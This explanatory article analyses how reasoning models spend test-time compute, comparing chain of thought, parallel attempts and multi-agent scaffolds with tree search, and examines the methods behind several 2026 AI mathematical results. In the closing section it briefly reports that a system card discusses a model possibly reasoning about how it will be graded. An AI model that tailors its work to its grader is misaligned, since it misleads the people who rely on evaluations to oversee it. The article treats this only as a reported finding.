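The remark about hard-to-verify tasks is more relevant to training. R1-Zero could learn mathematics from a program that compared its final answer with a known one, but a proof several pages long has no single answer to compare. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Hsu said the ability to grade such outputs was one of the project's contributions. So OpenAI probably used a learned judge, which might be an outcome reward model or a PRM, in training or at answer time. When asked how they trained the model, Wei said only that reinforcement learning rewards good behaviour and penalises bad behaviour.

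### What Noam Brown has said since

Brown has compared language models to AlphaGo, with the chain of thought in the role of MCTS. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he described three stages in AlphaGo's development: training on human games, large-scale computation at answer time through MCTS, and self-play. He said language models had the first stage and reasoning models now supplied the second, but they lacked the third. In a two-player game like Go, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Mathematics has no opponent, so it isn't clear what self-play would converge on.

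Brown makes the same substitution in *RL for LLMs*, his slides for a 2026 Stanford lecture. He shows how much search at answer time helped in poker and Go, asks whether language models have a general way to use such computation, and then turns to chain of thought, majority voting and o1. One example is Minerva, an earlier Google model whose score on MATH rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with majority voting, though the gains stopped before 100 samples.

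The slides also explain why OpenAI began using several agents. A chain of thought is serial, so the waiting time eventually becomes a bottleneck. Best-of-N and voting are faster because the attempts run in parallel, but Brown calls them less compute-efficient. By his rough account, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and the Olympiad model for hours, while scaffolds now work for days or weeks. A scaffold is a program that runs a model repeatedly, gives it tools and passes results along. An outside program therefore often controls the longest runs of 2026, but it manages agents and messages, which is different from running MCTS.

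In *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a student's notes on the lecture, Liu lists "search over reasoning traces" among the ways to use more computation. The text of Brown's slides does not include this item, and the notes present it as a general strategy, not as something OpenAI does, so it would be a mistake to take it as a disclosure.

In a 2026 interview, transcribed by The Transcript Desk as *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, Brown also said that learning from scratch, as AlphaZero did, had worked badly in the video game StarCraft and was not very practical for language models. He was talking about learning without human data, though the remark is easy to misread as a rejection of tree search.

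### The mathematical results of 2026

AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026, using very different amounts of computation where their developers have given figures:

| Result | Agents | Output tokens | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem, May | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | about 60 | 31 million | over a day and a half |
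| Euler equations, September | nearly 100 | not reported separately | about 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes equations, September | about 10,000 | 130 billion | 88 hours |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | not reported | not reported | about six weeks |

An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements with many more such pairs than Erdős expected. OpenAI (2026) attributed the proof to a general-purpose reasoning model, and not to a system "scaffolded to search through proof strategies". This is the clearest denial by any of the three companies that a major result came from an explicit search procedure.

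OpenAI also released an abridged version of the model's chain of thought and a plot of how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. All this suggests that the model thought for a long time in text. It doesn't rule out parallel attempts, because a general-purpose setting like the one in the Pro models would not count as a scaffold for searching proof strategies.

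In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose results came from an internal version of its next major model. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but did not say how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. OpenAI has not published the original reasoning, only a document in which the model reconstructs how each proof came together. Such a reconstruction can leave out abandoned attempts, so it is poor evidence of how the model explored.

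OpenAI also released the prompt it used for one successful proof. Scientific American reports that the prompt included an instruction to delegate work to as many as 64 agents in parallel. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland thought most of the prompt was there to get the model to put in enough effort.

Anthropic's August result shows in more detail how such agents can divide the work. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, lie on a certain line. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. After an employee who was not a mathematician told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, known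 as subagents.

Two subagents developed the key ideas and 13 gave them suggestions. Another 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. So half the subagents contributed nothing to the proof, much as most branches of a search tree don't lead to a solution. But Claude assigned the tasks by writing instructions in text, and other copies of the model checked the arguments by reading them. Anthropic mentions no numerical values or rule for choosing branches.

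OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, was thousands of times larger. Its agents proved that a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Different groups received different versions of the problem, with some told to find a proof and others a disproof.

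People made several of the main decisions about how to allocate computation. About 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI's staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also says that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents.

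This resembles tree search in one way, because effort moved towards lines of work that had gone well. But people made that decision here after reading results, whereas MCTS uses a formula based on visit counts and average values. The groups also received each other's findings as text, which the branches of a standard search tree do not.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and members of the Lean community confirmed the next day that it is correct. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude.

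The main source on the method is a four-page note by Alpöge. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument.

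That describes a long collaboration in which a person picked the direction, but it leaves open how Claude worked on the problem each time. Claude may have written single chains of thought, run dozens of subagents as in August, or sampled many attempts and kept whatever Lean accepted. Because Lean could check every step, even a tree search like AlphaProof's would have been feasible. Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

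Judging by the proof's length, several copies of Claude probably wrote the Lean in parallel, unless a program generated much of the code. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. If a line of Lean averages ten tokens, the final text contains about 170 million tokens. A single stream at 50 tokens a second would need 39 days just to write that out, with no time for drafts or mathematics. The ideas in the proof could still have come from one chain of thought.

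### What prices, waiting times and token counts can show

Prices are the least informative evidence. OpenAI's product page *GPT-5 pro* lists a price of $120 per million output tokens and warns that some requests take several minutes. OpenAI has said that this model uses parallel compute, so part of the price presumably pays for attempts the customer never sees. But a developer can charge for hidden attempts either by billing for their tokens or by raising the price of visible tokens, and the price also includes a profit margin. Lambert once took the price of o1-preview as a sign of branching, but the price had a simpler explanation.

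Waiting times can show that a service generated several streams of tokens in parallel. If it generated 1.28 million tokens and answered within five minutes, it averaged at least about 4,300 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second per stream, at least 43 streams must have run at once.

They can't show how the streams were related. The same 1.28 million tokens would cover 64 independent attempts of 20,000 tokens each, or about 85 attempts of the same length in a tree where each pair shares its first 10,000 tokens. The customer would get one answer after a similar wait in both cases. Outsiders could test o3 for shared beginnings only because ARC Prize had published the number of samples along with the token totals.

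The Navier–Stokes total of 130 billion tokens, divided among 10,000 agents, is 13 million each, or about 41 tokens a second over 88 hours. If most of the agents joined only after the first 50 hours, the rate would be about 95 tokens a second. A single stream of text per agent could produce either rate, so it is unlikely that every agent ran dozens of hidden branches, unless OpenAI left discarded text out of its total.

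Cost estimates for the same run are rougher, because the agents ran on an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what that model costs to run. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that price, which is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

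### What remains secret

OpenAI has not explained how its Pro models turn parallel attempts into one answer. Its description would fit a vote, a learned scorer, or a final chain of thought that takes all the attempts as input. OpenAI also has not described how the Olympiad model's agents worked together or what graded the proofs.

Much less is known about training. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, its vice president of research for training, Aidan Clark, declined to tell Fortune (2025) which training methods had improved the model. OpenAI attributed GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Google credited its Olympiad result partly to "novel reinforcement learning techniques". As with o1, outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions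 whether a developer used trees, step scorers or value models.

Astra writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses the possibility that the model reasons there about how it will be graded. InfoQ (2026) reports that in Codex, Astra can keep notes when it runs out of room in one context window (the text it can process at once) and can search its earlier windows. This search is ordinary text lookup, which lets a single line of work continue for longer and involves no branching.

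A developer could also use multi-agent runs for training, by having thousands of agents solve a problem and then training one model to produce the solution in a single chain of thought. This would be AlphaZero's training loop with a group of agents in place of the tree search. No company has said that it does this. Brown told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that OpenAI had used, or planned to use, the Olympiad team's techniques in other systems, but he did not say how.
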